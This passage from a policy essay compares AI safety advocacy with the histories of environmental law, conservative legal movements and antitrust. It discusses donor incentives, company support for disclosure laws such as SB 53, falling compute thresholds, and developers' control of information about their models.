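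That year Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act, which Senator Henry Jackson had devised with almost no help from the large environmental groups. A vague clause in the act required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects. The groups barely noticed the act at first, but environmentalists later realised they could sue an agency that did the study badly or not at all, and courts read the clause generously. The support structure in this case did little to get the law passed, but its lawsuits gave the law much of its effect.

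AI safety is funded by a few very rich donors, as neoliberalism was, but its benefits would go to the public at large, as those of environmentalism do. Most of its donors would not get richer from stricter rules, and several have held stakes in Anthropic, which such rules might slow down. AI safety also lacks the broad, urgent public demand that carried environmental laws through Congress.

Companies' support for some rules complicates this. Anthropic and OpenAI have both backed disclosure laws such as SB 53. They may be sincere, but these laws require little beyond what the leading developers already did. Companies have been much less enthusiastic about rules that could stop a release, such as SB 1047. Muehlhauser's caution therefore applies much more strongly to rules that would let an outsider block a release than to disclosure laws. The history of the first conservative law firms supports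 the same caution, since their business patrons abandoned the cause when it became expensive.

### Why the lessons may not transfer to AI

The conservative donors had time to make mistakes. Their first law firms opened in the 1970s, Horowitz explained in 1980 what was wrong with them, and the Institute for Justice opened in 1991. Epoch AI estimates that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate it would halve fifteen times in a decade, and a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would then take about 3 × 10²¹, far below every threshold in current law. Nobody knows whether that rate will last, but a movement that needs ten years to correct its strategy could end up regulating the wrong systems. Advocates can save time by trying several approaches at once. California, New York and Illinois are already trying somewhat different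 laws.

Those bets help only if somebody can tell which ones worked. Conservative donors could count the cases their lawyers won. Antitrust scholars could measure prices after a merger, and anyone in Los Angeles could see the smog. The catastrophes that most worry AI safety researchers have not happened, experts disagree about whether they will, and nobody can measure a fall in the risk. Researchers can run experiments on existing models and study real incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face, so they are better placed than the advocates of molecular nanotechnology. But legislators still have to judge how well small incidents predict large ones.

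The companies that AI rules would cover also hold most of the relevant information. This was less true in antitrust, where outsiders could see many prices and the FTC could order companies to hand over data for studies of whole industries. But that advantage depended on staff. Lancieri and colleagues report that the FTC's economics bureau lost about 115 employees in the 1980s, about half of them through cuts to its research, especially its own data collection. They warn that an industry can capture honest, independent experts by knowing more than the experts do. Richard Posner could challenge a whole field of law after six weeks of study because the cases were public, but an outsider cannot learn how an unreleased AI model behaves unless the developer agrees to disclose it or a law requires disclosure.
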